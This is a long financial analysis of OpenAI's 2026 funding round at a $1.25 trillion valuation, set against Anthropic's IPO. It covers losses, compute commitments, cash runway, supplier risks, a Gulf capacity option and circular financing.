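Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the British wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes".

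The shares began trading on Thursday 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and closed at roughly $97, about 17% above it. *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about* (Tully, 2026) reports that Jay Ritter, an academic who studies IPOs, estimated that Anthropic had given up about $20 billion by selling too cheaply. A 17% gain on the public offering alone comes to only $16 billion, so the estimate probably includes the private sale.

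Singh reports in *Anthropic's $83 IPO* that the shares fell 8.5% the next day, in a wider sell-off in which Nvidia lost about 14%. Investors who had bought at the offer price were still up 7%, but those who had bought at the opening were down by a fifth. Pejic reports that the price dropped to about $82 the following week and then rose above $110 on 1 December. He attributes the rise to Anthropic's inclusion in a major share index and to news that its models might have broken some encryption standards. At $110, the company was worth about $2 trillion, the valuation investors had originally expected.

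### The two companies compared

The table uses the same periods for both companies where figures exist. OpenAI's results for the first half of 2026 come from a Wall Street Journal report summarized in CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026), and its 2025 net loss comes from the audited accounts that Zitron saw. The operating losses include stock-based pay.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
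| Net loss, 2025 | $38.5 billion | $42 billion |
| Revenue, January–June 2026 | $12.4 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Operating loss, January–June 2026 | $21.6 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 49% | 47% |
| Operating loss, July–September 2026 | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, July–September 2026 | –109% | 15% |
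| Compute commitments | Over $665 billion (July) | About $895 billion (2 November) |
| Valuation at which investors bought in November | $1.25 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Valuation divided by four times third-quarter revenue | 31 | 22 |

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* noted in June that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners gross. Counting them net would raise Anthropic's multiple from 22 to about 24, still well below OpenAI's 31. The adjusted margins are harder to compare than the figures in the other rows because OpenAI has not published what it excludes from its own.

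Pejic writes that OpenAI's operating losses in the third quarter were 24 times Anthropic's. The arithmetic is right, since $13.5 billion divided by $567 million is 23.8. Choosing gross or net revenue reporting does not affect this ratio, because including a partner's cut adds the same amount to revenue and to costs.

But the ratio is a poor measure of how far apart the companies are, because Anthropic's loss was so close to zero. For the first half of the year the ratio was 31. For the second quarter it is meaningless because Anthropic made a profit, and it would be meaningless for the third quarter too without the donation charges. The difference in dollars is more useful. In the third quarter, OpenAI lost $12.9 billion more than Anthropic on $7 billion less revenue. It spent about $23.5 billion, a third more than Anthropic's $17.5 billion.

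OpenAI has some advantages that the table leaves out. ChatGPT still leads among consumers, although Pejic says the lead is shrinking. OpenAI also grew slightly faster than Anthropic in the third quarter. In the second quarter, it had grown by just 18%, while Anthropic's revenue more than doubled. An investor who bought OpenAI's shares in early November may have believed it was catching up.

When investors signed OpenAI's first close at the end of October, Anthropic's expected valuation ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At the upper end, Anthropic would have cost about 29 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, close to OpenAI's 31. By the evening of 18 November, investors knew that the offer price valued Anthropic at only 22 times revenue, but those in OpenAI's first close had already paid.

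### Was OpenAI the "biggest loser"?

One investor called OpenAI the "biggest loser" of Anthropic's IPO. Pejic similarly argues that Anthropic can now raise money on the stock market while OpenAI cannot, and that few investors would choose OpenAI over a larger rival with much smaller losses unless OpenAI's shares were very cheap. He expects an OpenAI IPO to come "nowhere near" a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

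How well this holds up depends on Anthropic's share price. If investors valued both companies at the same multiple of third-quarter revenue, an Anthropic share price of $83 would make OpenAI worth about $885 billion, only slightly more than OpenAI's valuation in March. OpenAI would be worth $1.03 trillion at Anthropic's first-day close of about $97, and $1.17 trillion at $110. Anthropic's shares would have to reach about $117 to support OpenAI's price on this basis. An equal multiple probably overvalues OpenAI because of its losses, but on revenue alone, "nowhere near" was too strong by 1 December.

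Pejic also argues that the IPO made things harder for OpenAI because Anthropic's shares did not soar, though by the prices he gives, they rose by a third in a week. As evidence that OpenAI is losing business customers, he cites a Menlo Ventures report that puts Anthropic's share of company spending on access to AI models at 55%, almost twice OpenAI's. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so the number deserves some caution, but the revenue figures are consistent with it.

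OpenAI cut its target almost three weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, so the result of the IPO cannot explain the cut. At most, the prospect of the IPO contributed. OpenAI also had other problems, including its losses and doubts about its revenue.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic's filing hurt OpenAI. OpenAI might have found investors more easily if Anthropic had stayed private, because funds would have had more cash and no market price to compare. But a failed Anthropic IPO would probably have been worse for OpenAI than a successful one. If the public had refused to buy shares in the company with higher revenue and almost no operating loss, investors would have had little reason to expect a good price for OpenAI in 2027.

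The remark fits the part of OpenAI's round that was still unfilled in December better than it fits the October cut. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, links the delay to investors' new ability to check OpenAI's price against Anthropic's. The comparison can move in either direction. An investor comparing the two in the last week of November, with Anthropic at $82, would have found OpenAI's shares very expensive. A week later the gap would have looked much smaller, but the investor might also have regretted not buying Anthropic.

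## The first $11 billion and the search for the rest

Investors wired OpenAI $11 billion on Friday 6 November, a week after its deadline for signatures, people familiar with the payment told Bloomberg. One source gave Reuters the same amount, but OpenAI has not published it. Friar has since spoken publicly about a round at a $1.25 trillion valuation, so the valuation is now better established than the amount received.

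The first close looks weak next to the $30 billion target, but less so next to the March round. In March, all the investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank put in $12 billion combined. OpenAI raised nearly as much in November, at a share price roughly 45% higher. The comparison makes the autumn round look somewhat stronger than it was, because SoftBank also took part and its contribution is unknown.

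### Who paid, and who was only expected to

Bloomberg's sources did not name the investors, according to Deutscher. Two investors told Reuters that SoftBank and MGX had taken part. Press accounts also name Coatue and T. Rowe Price, a large US fund manager, among those that paid. How much each investor put in is not public.

| Investor | Evidence that it took part |
|---|---|
| Coatue | Named as having paid in the first close; CNBC had named it as a lead investor |
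| T. Rowe Price | Named as having paid in the first close |
| SoftBank | Two investors told Reuters that it took part |
| MGX | Two investors told Reuters that it took part; CNBC had named investors from the United Arab Emirates as leads |
| Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund | The Financial Times listed them as expected participants, without reporting a payment |
| Microsoft | Deutscher mentions it as a possible participant because it joined at least four earlier rounds |

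The evidence for Microsoft is the weakest, since it rests only on past behavior.

The Financial Times published a list of expected participants on 30 October and another on 1 December. The December list, as Faisal gives it, adds only SoftBank to the five firms on the October one, so it is little help in working out where the missing $9 billion might come from. At least three of the six, Coatue, MGX and SoftBank, had reportedly taken part by early November. They could still buy more, but after another month of selling, no large new investor had appeared in public reports.

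SoftBank's participation is also weaker evidence of demand than a new investor's would be. At the new price, the $30 billion of shares SoftBank agreed to buy in the March round would be worth about $44 billion. If the autumn round had failed, SoftBank might have had to report a smaller gain, so it had a reason to support the price even if it wouldn't have chosen OpenAI as a new investment. MGX and Coatue also invested in March, but their holdings are much smaller.

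### How banks sell private shares to individuals

OpenAI planned to raise much of the remainder from family offices and wealthy individuals, and told its shareholders that this would take a few weeks. In March it had raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks. To raise the whole remainder this way, it would need three times as much, at a much higher price and in a worse market.

In a typical sale of this kind, the company agrees with a bank on a price and a maximum amount. The bank sets up a fund solely to own the company's shares, and the bank's advisers offer stakes to suitable clients. The clients sign confidentiality agreements, read an offering document and send their money to the fund, which makes a single large purchase. They own part of the fund rather than shares in their own names, and the fund's manager usually votes on their behalf. A family office with enough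 money may skip the fund and buy shares directly.

Companies use these funds partly because of a limit in US securities law. A private company with more than $10 million in assets generally has to start publishing regular accounts once 2,000 people or institutions hold a class of its shares, or once 500 holders fail the wealth and expertise tests. Employees who received their shares as pay mostly don't count, and a fund normally counts as one holder, however many clients it has. Selling $9 billion of shares directly to individuals in $1 million pieces would put OpenAI far over the limit and require it to publish regular accounts.

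To avoid the rules for mutual funds, the fund must generally either have no more than 100 investors or accept only very wealthy ones, which for individuals means having at least $5 million in investments. Banks therefore tend to offer these deals to their richest clients first. The basic test for buying private shares requires only an income above $200,000 a year, a net worth above $1 million excluding the buyer's home, or certain financial licenses.

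A small investor who fails these tests can still own a little of OpenAI through a mutual fund that holds its shares, such as some run by T. Rowe Price. The investor can leave the fund on any business day but has no say in whether it buys OpenAI shares or how many.

The fees and minimum investment for OpenAI's offering are not public. In similar deals, banks and fund managers may charge an upfront fee, a yearly fee and a share of any profit. For example, a client who invests $100,000 might pay $2,000 at the start, $1,000 after a year and 10% of any profit.

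| Change in OpenAI's share price after a year | Client's result after fees |
|---|---|
| +20% | +14.9% |
| No change | –3.0% |
| –20% | –22.6% |

The client also can't easily leave the fund. Selling a stake normally requires the manager's consent, and after an IPO the fund may have to hold the shares for about six more months.

Individual investors rarely negotiate, which makes them attractive to a company that is struggling to raise money from institutions. A fund investing $500 million can ask for a lower price, more financial information or special rights, whereas a client investing $500,000 through a bank can only accept the terms or decline. The company can keep its valuation and look for more buyers. It also gains supporters who may buy again at the IPO. However, it reaches them through advisers, who risk losing a client if the investment goes badly. If the advisers think the price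 is too high, many of their clients will never seriously consider investing.

### The Financial Times report of 1 December

By the beginning of December, the sale seemed to be going badly. The Financial Times spoke to six people familiar with the fundraising. According to Faisal's summary of their account, OpenAI had given investors more time to commit but was struggling to raise more than the first $11 billion. One financial adviser said that no wealthy clients had expressed interest in the round, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors to get the deal done.

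Kitson expands this to several advisers and an "unprecedented" lack of interest, while Landymore and Faisal mention only one adviser. A single adviser may have only a few dozen clients, and another bank could have had more success. The remark still matters because OpenAI was counting on clients like these for much of the money. Almost four weeks after the first close, there was no report that more money had arrived.

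"Arm twisting" could mean that OpenAI reminded shareholders that a failed round would hurt the value of their shares, or hinted that those who helped would get better treatment at the IPO. An adviser to wealthy individuals may know about talks with large funds only secondhand. But the description fits the names in the reports, since SoftBank, MGX, Coatue and Sequoia were all shareholders already.

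The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) describes OpenAI's ability to raise cash as a core concern for investors, second only to its valuation. The two concerns are connected because investors who expect a company to need to sell more shares soon have a reason to wait for the next sale, which may be cheaper. The Information reported at the start of December that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. At that average rate, the missing $9 billion would last about ten weeks.

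Borrowing the money would be difficult. Kitson notes that OpenAI has no official credit rating, which is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Lenders must therefore judge the risk themselves, and they usually charge high interest rates to companies with large losses.

Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at less than $1.25 trillion unless the mood towards AI improved. Kitson writes that analysts warn OpenAI may have to lower the valuation of the current round. Faisal's version is probably closer to the original because it is more specific about the speakers and the IPO.

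Anyone who agrees with those two investors has little reason to buy now, because waiting until 2027 should get them the same shares for less. Pejic calls OpenAI's position a "down-round trap" and argues that a low IPO price would leave it short of cash and damage its image as an AI leader. OpenAI has a similar problem in the private round, where keeping its price would put off cautious buyers and cutting it again would confirm their fears.

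Companies sometimes solve this problem with an IPO ratchet, which compensates investors for a low listing price, much as a full ratchet compensates them in a down round. It is unknown whether OpenAI has offered anyone such terms.

Some backers were also irritated that OpenAI had presented the fall in its valuation as a benefit, according to Kitson. The lower price did benefit new buyers, whose money now bought 12% more shares than at $1.4 trillion. But many of the investors OpenAI approached were already shareholders, and the lower price also reduced their gain on the shares they had.

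Landymore correctly reports that OpenAI's operating loss in one quarter exceeded Anthropic's operating losses over its whole history. Kitson writes that OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion was larger than all of Anthropic's losses since it was founded, which is wrong for net losses because Anthropic's came to $42 billion in 2025 alone.

The unnamed investors also had their own interests. Those still considering the round would benefit if bad publicity led OpenAI to lower its price. The investor who called OpenAI the "biggest loser" of Anthropic's IPO owned shares in both companies, which makes a simple grudge against OpenAI less likely. Another told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble", a complaint about AI investments in general.

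### What OpenAI has said

On 6 November, the day the money arrived, Friar discussed the company's plans with CNBC. The Democratic victory in the midterm elections had raised fears of stricter rules for data centers. Asked about the result, she said her concern was "how do we keep investing to meet customer demand", according to Reuters' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* (2026). She also defended raising money when it is available. On this view, timing matters more than the amount, because a company that needs a lot of capital should accept it before the need becomes urgent.

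Two days earlier Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had admitted that growth slowed in the first half of the year. Deutscher writes that he said it had picked up after the company released its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, and the quarterly revenue figures support his account.

At an event held by the news site Semafor on 16 November, Friar called the round unplanned and opportunistic. She said it began when a well-known publication, which she did not name, wrongly reported that OpenAI was raising money, leading investors to get in touch (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO*). The earlier reports by the Financial Times and CNBC support the idea that investors approached OpenAI first.

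Her account explains how the round began better than it explains what happened afterwards. OpenAI soon asked for a higher valuation than those investors had proposed, set a deadline, and later extended it. A company that only wanted to take advantage of unexpected interest could have stopped at $11 billion. OpenAI may have started without a plan and come to depend on the money later, or it may have wanted to raise money all along and found the unsolicited calls a convenient explanation.

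Altman said at the same event that investors were bullish on AI and journalists were more skeptical. Anthropic's IPO soon showed that he was right about some investors, but investors who were enthusiastic about AI could still decline to buy OpenAI's shares at the price it wanted. Asked whether his company might end up like Lyft, the ride-hailing firm that fell far behind Uber, Altman replied, "That is not a worry." Lyft had listed before Uber, which shows that going second need not be a disadvantage. The Financial Times made the same comparison in December, but said it was too soon to conclude that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry.

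OpenAI answered the December report by repeating its growth figures for the third quarter, including the doubling of annualized enterprise revenue. (Kitson writes that the number of business customers doubled, which is probably a misreading.) OpenAI also said it had 1.2 billion weekly users and that nearly 100 million of them, about 8%, paid. These are the figures of a large and popular business, but they end in September and don't include costs.

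OpenAI has also told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. The 2026 forecast is easy to believe. OpenAI took in $22.4 billion from January to September, and three months at a rate of $50 billion a year would add $12.5 billion, bringing the total to $34.9 billion. OpenAI could therefore reach $35 billion with almost no growth after September. If annualized revenue had climbed steadily to the $70 billion that OpenAI predicted in October, the total for the year would be about $37 billion.

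The forecast for 2027 is much harder to meet. Starting from an annual rate of $50 billion in December, revenue would have to grow about 11% a month to total $105 billion in 2027, ending the year at an annual rate of about $175 billion. That pace looks very optimistic given the Wall Street Journal's report that annualized revenue was flat between September and November, although OpenAI did grow faster than that in the summer.

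CFi.CN's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026), published on 4 December, describes Friar's reply to some of the criticism at an AI event in San Francisco. She denied that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO. She said investors mostly asked her about trust and how OpenAI would make money. On money, she answered that the company could earn more from its many free users, partly through advertising, and that its spending on AI was meant to produce future revenue rather than immediate returns. On trust, she said OpenAI would hold back a model it judged too powerful to release.

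She also said suitable investors were still welcome to become shareholders, but she gave no new total for the round. According to the latest reports, it was still about $9 billion short of its target.

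## What the smaller round means for OpenAI's computing plans

In July, OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030. In October it cut its funding target by $10 billion, which is 1.2% of that spending and too little to force the company to give up a data center. The weak round could still hurt OpenAI if the company needed the cash soon, or if the round made lenders and suppliers more cautious. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the company has not disclosed how it will use the money.

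### What OpenAI has agreed to buy

The often quoted total of $1.4 trillion is out of date. Altman gave it in November 2025 for computing commitments over eight years, and it is unrelated to the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought this autumn. By February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. In July it prepared a presentation for a computing deal, later obtained by the Financial Times, that gave a figure of $856 billion. That is 43% above the February figure, but Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the July figure also covers infrastructure, so a wider definition may explain part of the increase.

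Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated in November that the agreements OpenAI and its partners have disclosed would cost $614 billion by 2030, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) gives a total of $730.4 billion for OpenAI. AIStockWire, which tracks such contracts, counts them at full value, including maximum amounts that OpenAI may never spend.

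| Total | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | OpenAI, February | Planned compute spending by 2030 |
| Over $665 billion | The Information, July | Chip and data center commitments |
| $856 billion | OpenAI's July presentation | Planned spending on compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030 |
| $750 billion | Wall Street Journal, by September | Expected compute spending by 2030 |
| $614 billion | Bernstein, 9 November | Spending by 2030 under disclosed agreements |
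| $730.4 billion | AIStockWire, 14 November | Full value of signed contracts, whenever payment falls due |

If OpenAI's July plan and Moerdler's estimate are both right, about $242 billion of the planned spending has no disclosed contract behind it. This is the spending OpenAI could most easily reduce, and it is about 24 times the $10 billion cut to the funding target. The true figure may be smaller, because some contracts are secret and the plan may include equipment that Moerdler did not count.

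The signed contracts are mostly with three large cloud companies.

| Supplier | Size | What is known about how binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Signed; cancellation terms not public |
| Microsoft | About $250 billion | Signed; cancellation terms not public |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | Signed; cancellation terms not public |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | A ceiling, partly cancelable |
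| Cerebras, a chipmaker | About $20 billion | Partly cancelable |
| Gulf capacity | Not public | An option, with no duty to lease |

The Cerebras figure is what remains of AIStockWire's total after subtracting the other four. The Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon contracts add up to $688 billion, or 94% of the total, and outsiders can't tell how much of that OpenAI could cancel. Anthropic had to disclose such terms in its S-1, but OpenAI's will probably stay unknown until it publishes its own S-1.

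None of this money is due immediately. According to 杨, the contracts with the three cloud companies typically run for five to eight years, and OpenAI pays as each batch of capacity comes into use. If a site opens late, OpenAI pays later. Moerdler's estimate assumes every project runs on schedule, so construction delays and cancellations would lower it.

### The forecast of $278 billion

In a July presentation, OpenAI forecast negative free cash flow, or cash burn, of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, down from the $305 billion it had expected in May. It has to cover this shortfall with money from investors, lenders or savings. OpenAI also forecast that revenue would rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 and total about $840 billion over the five years, according to 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*.

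OpenAI plans to spend more on computing than it expects to earn from customers. If it paid for all $856 billion of computing by the end of 2030, the bill would exceed its expected revenue by $16 billion, leaving $262 billion of the forecast cash burn for staff, marketing and everything else. OpenAI probably won't pay the full amount by then. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction, which is how the planned spending could rise while the expected cash burn fell.

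Suppose a data center costs $10 billion. If OpenAI builds it in 2028, it spends all $10 billion that year. If a partner builds it and charges OpenAI $2 billion a year for eight years from 2029, OpenAI pays $16 billion in total but only $4 billion by the end of 2030. This lowers spending in the five-year forecast but raises it in later years. Moerdler expects annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031, the year after the forecast ends.

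$278 billion spread evenly over five years is $55.6 billion a year, or $4.6 billion a month. On 1 December The Information reported more recent expectations of $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027, both below that average. The table shows how many months each sum would cover at these rates.

| Sum | At the five-year average | At the 2026 rate | At the 2027 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (the cut) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
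| $11 billion (the first close) | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| $20 billion (the new target) | 4.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| $30 billion (the old target) | 6.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

The average is misleading because the spending is uneven. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* that OpenAI burned $8.5 billion in 2025. If the $278 billion forecast still holds, $45 billion this year and $40 billion next year leave $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate, $10 billion would last less than two months, a shorter time than it would last now.

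However, the forecast may not hold. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that this year's cash burn would be roughly 80% above an earlier forecast, which must have been about $25 billion. OpenAI's expected cash needs for 2026 alone have therefore grown by about $20 billion, twice the cut to its funding target. If the July presentation used the lower figure and OpenAI does not make up the difference later, the five-year total would be nearly $300 billion.

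Small errors in the revenue forecast also matter more than the cut. If revenue to 2030 came in 1.2% below $840 billion and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would need another $10 billion. The company has told investors to expect $105 billion of revenue in 2027, three times this year's $35 billion. Adding expected cash burn to revenue gives a rough estimate of planned spending, which rises from $80 billion in 2026 to $145 billion in 2027. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, the same spending would burn $75 billion instead of $40 billion.

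### How long the cash might last

OpenAI has not published its cash balance, but an estimate can start from the March round. This estimate assumes that investors had paid the full $122 billion by the end of October, that OpenAI had no other money at the start of 2026, and that it burns $45 billion this year, $40 billion in 2027 and $193 billion evenly over the three years after that.

| Autumn round brings in | Cash at the end of 2027 | Money runs out |
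|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $37 billion | July 2028 |
| $11 billion | $48 billion | September 2028 |
| $20 billion | $57 billion | November 2028 |
| $30 billion | $67 billion | January 2029 |

The first row is consistent with the Financial Times report that 鲍 summarizes, in which OpenAI expected its March money to last until at least 2028. The real dates should be somewhat later because OpenAI must have had some cash in January, but weaker revenue would bring them forward.

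On these assumptions, the smaller target means OpenAI would run out of money about two months sooner, in late 2028 instead of early 2029. It could keep building through 2027 without the missing $10 billion. But it has to raise more money well before 2028, because a supplier about to spend billions on a data center for OpenAI wants to know that the company will be able to pay for years. The smaller round matters mostly because it affects what that money will cost.

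### Debt, leases and the IPO

*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to use debt markets to pay for its growth, as Anthropic does. Lenders care how much equity a company has raised because shareholders lose their money first. If a company with $30 billion of equity and $10 billion of debt loses three quarters of its value, its lenders can still be repaid in full. With $20 billion of equity and $20 billion of debt, the same loss would cost them half their money. Lenders therefore charge more or lend less when a company replaces equity with debt.

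OpenAI's lack of a credit rating makes this worse, since many bond funds may buy little or no unrated debt. The US government was paying almost 5% on ten-year bonds at the end of October, so even a very safe company could not borrow cheaply. Borrowing the missing $10 billion at a hypothetical 10% would cost OpenAI $1 billion a year in interest. It could afford the interest if it met its revenue forecast, but it would still have to repay the $10 billion.

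OpenAI can lease a data center without paying to build it. The owner usually borrows the money for construction, and lenders consider whether the tenant can pay rent for many years. If the owner borrowed the whole $30 billion that a one-gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates is expected to cost, each extra percentage point of interest would add $300 million a year, which the owner would probably try to pass on in the rent. A financially stronger company can guarantee OpenAI's payments, but it will want something in return.

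Some partners also own the chips OpenAI uses. Oracle does at a site under construction in New Mexico, according to *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects the site to have the computing power of about 5.1 million H100s, a widely used older Nvidia chip, by the end of 2028. Under this arrangement, Oracle has to find the money first. A weak OpenAI round can make Oracle's lenders and shareholders less willing to pay for the next site, even though it doesn't reduce Oracle's cash.

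Suppliers can also lend to their customers, usually by letting them pay later. Oracle included this kind of lending, called vendor financing, in the plan it presented to investors on 28 October. A chipmaker that gives Oracle more time to pay indirectly helps OpenAI, because Oracle can install the chips before it has all the money for them. If the chipmaker starts to doubt that OpenAI will pay Oracle, it may ask for its money sooner.

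The IPO could bring in more than any of these, but the amount depends on the price. To raise $50 billion in new money, OpenAI would have to sell 3.8% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 5.5% at its March valuation of $852 billion. Existing shareholders would dislike selling at the lower valuation, but it would pay for just as many data centers. The greater risk is that OpenAI cannot sell enough shares at any price it will accept, as happened with the $30 billion target in October.

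There is no public evidence yet that a lender or landlord has demanded worse terms from OpenAI because of the smaller round. The terms of such deals are mostly secret, so one could have done so without it becoming public.

### Suppliers that depend on OpenAI

Oracle has the most at stake in OpenAI. On Friday 20 November it wrote on X that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfill its contract with OpenAI, and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. Oracle posted this one minute after the US stock market closed and didn't say which reports it meant (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The Nasdaq had just lost 5.3%. Oracle's shares rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

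Oracle raised $20 billion in early November by selling shares and bonds, so investors were still willing to finance a large OpenAI supplier days after OpenAI missed its own target. Oracle said it did not depend on further talks with vendors, since the vendor financing in its October plan was already in place. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) gives the same account. But "fully funded" means that Oracle can pay for the construction, and OpenAI still has to pay Oracle to use what it builds.

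Oracle expects its free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of its 2028 fiscal year (December 2027 to May 2028) and to exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029. OpenAI's payments must be an important part of that forecast. Under the estimate above, OpenAI would have to raise more money by late 2028, which falls in Oracle's fiscal 2029.

Smaller suppliers may be more vulnerable. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the AI companies' largest commitments with the suppliers' annual revenue. The commitments are 9.9 times annual revenue at Oracle, 2,057 times at SB Energy, SoftBank's energy and data center developer, and 3,133 times at the British data center company Nscale. The last two ratios are so high partly because SB Energy and Nscale have barely started selling, but both companies also have little other income to rely on if a customer pays late.

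CoreWeave is in between. Its contract with OpenAI is worth up to $22.4 billion, so OpenAI may spend less. Auton AI News, the site Blake writes for, put CoreWeave's debt at $51 billion in mid-October. CoreWeave has to service that debt even if its customers use less computing than it hoped.

Moerdler sees little near-term risk for the large cloud companies and worries more about specialists with expensive debt. The specialists can find other tenants for now because AI companies want more computing than they can get. If the shortage ends, the specialists may have to rent out the same chips for less while their interest costs stay the same. In early December, The Information reported that unsold servers and falling rental rates were testing demand for Nvidia's chips, which may be an early sign of this.

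SoftBank is both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it. It borrowed much of the money it put into OpenAI this year, and 鲍 lists its data center business among those that rely heavily on OpenAI contracts for future revenue. If OpenAI ran into trouble, SoftBank's shares in the company would lose value just as its data centers lost a customer. Microsoft faces similar risks but has a much larger business to absorb them. According to Ehsan, gains on Microsoft's OpenAI stake added only $207 million to its profit in the September quarter.

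### The option on computing capacity in the Gulf

The investors expected to be the largest in the round are from the United Arab Emirates, and they offer computing capacity as well as cash. Dina writes that the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new capacity in the region. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI seeks $20 billion after cutting funding target, FT says* describes this capacity as "newly developed computing capacity in the region", which could include sites outside the Emirates.

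An option gives OpenAI the right to rent capacity without obliging it to, so it adds to the company's commitments only if OpenAI uses it. It doesn't count as a data center that OpenAI has secured. The amount of capacity, the rent and the option's expiry date are not public. If the rent is fixed, the option could be valuable, because OpenAI could use it if prices elsewhere rise without having to use it if they fall. If OpenAI would have to pay the market rate, the option gives it little more than reserved access to the capacity.

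OpenAI already has a project in the country. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the start of work on a one-gigawatt data center, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. The data center, known as Stargate UAE, will cost about $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts should start operating in 2026. That was still the plan on 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). By early December there was no report that the site had opened.

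War has changed the plans for the rest of the campus. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by The Straits Times, Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near an air base that hosts US troops.

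Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Emirates were revising the plan. The authorities will probably spread the later phases over several locations, and they are considering underground halls and air defenses. The first phase is expected to continue with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress". These replies don't rule out the changes, since G42 also said it was continuously reviewing the details.

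G42 was already building the first gigawatt for OpenAI, so the new option more likely concerns the later phases or new sites, whose location, cost and opening date are the least certain. Blast-resistant concrete and extra power systems would raise the cost, which a landlord would want to recover through the rent. OpenAI has good reason to prefer an option to a lease, because an option would let it wait to see what the Emirates build and whether the region is safe.

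The four agreements that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, three days after the Financial Times report, are a separate matter, and none is a lease of computing capacity by OpenAI. *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a multi-year agreement with ADNOC, the state oil company, which will use OpenAI's software for tasks that include planning oil and gas fields. The software will run on G42's computers in the Emirates. OpenAI is the seller, so the deal should bring it revenue, but the companies haven't disclosed how much. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions work for Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund.

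### Money that goes in a circle

Abu Dhabi's state-backed companies are becoming OpenAI's investors, landlords and customers. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls one of them, G42, and chairs another, MGX. Part of what MGX invests in OpenAI could return to the UAE as rent. Critics call this circular financing and make the same complaint about Amazon and Nvidia.

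When a chipmaker invests in its own customer, the deal may make demand for chips look stronger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid anything. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker has in effect paid $4 billion for shares that both companies value at $10 billion. An investor who sells nothing to the AI company would be unwise to rely on that price.

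The Gulf option could distort OpenAI's valuation in the same way. If an Emirati investor puts in $5 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation and expects $500 million in profit from the lease, it is effectively paying $4.5 billion for the shares, which implies a valuation of about $1.13 trillion. These amounts are invented, and OpenAI may never use the option.

Circular deals also concentrate losses. In the late 1990s the equipment maker Lucent lent billions to young telephone companies so they could buy its products. When many of them failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the customers. SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia hold shares in OpenAI rather than loans, so if it failed, they would be repaid only after its lenders.

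One answer to this criticism is that the investments are too small to pay for the contracts. Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI, which has agreed to buy $138 billion of computing from Amazon, so at least $88 billion must come from elsewhere. OpenAI's customers paid it $10 billion in the third quarter, and most of them are not its investors. Investing in a customer can also be an ordinary business decision, since a supplier knows the industry well and would share in the profits of a company it is helping to grow.

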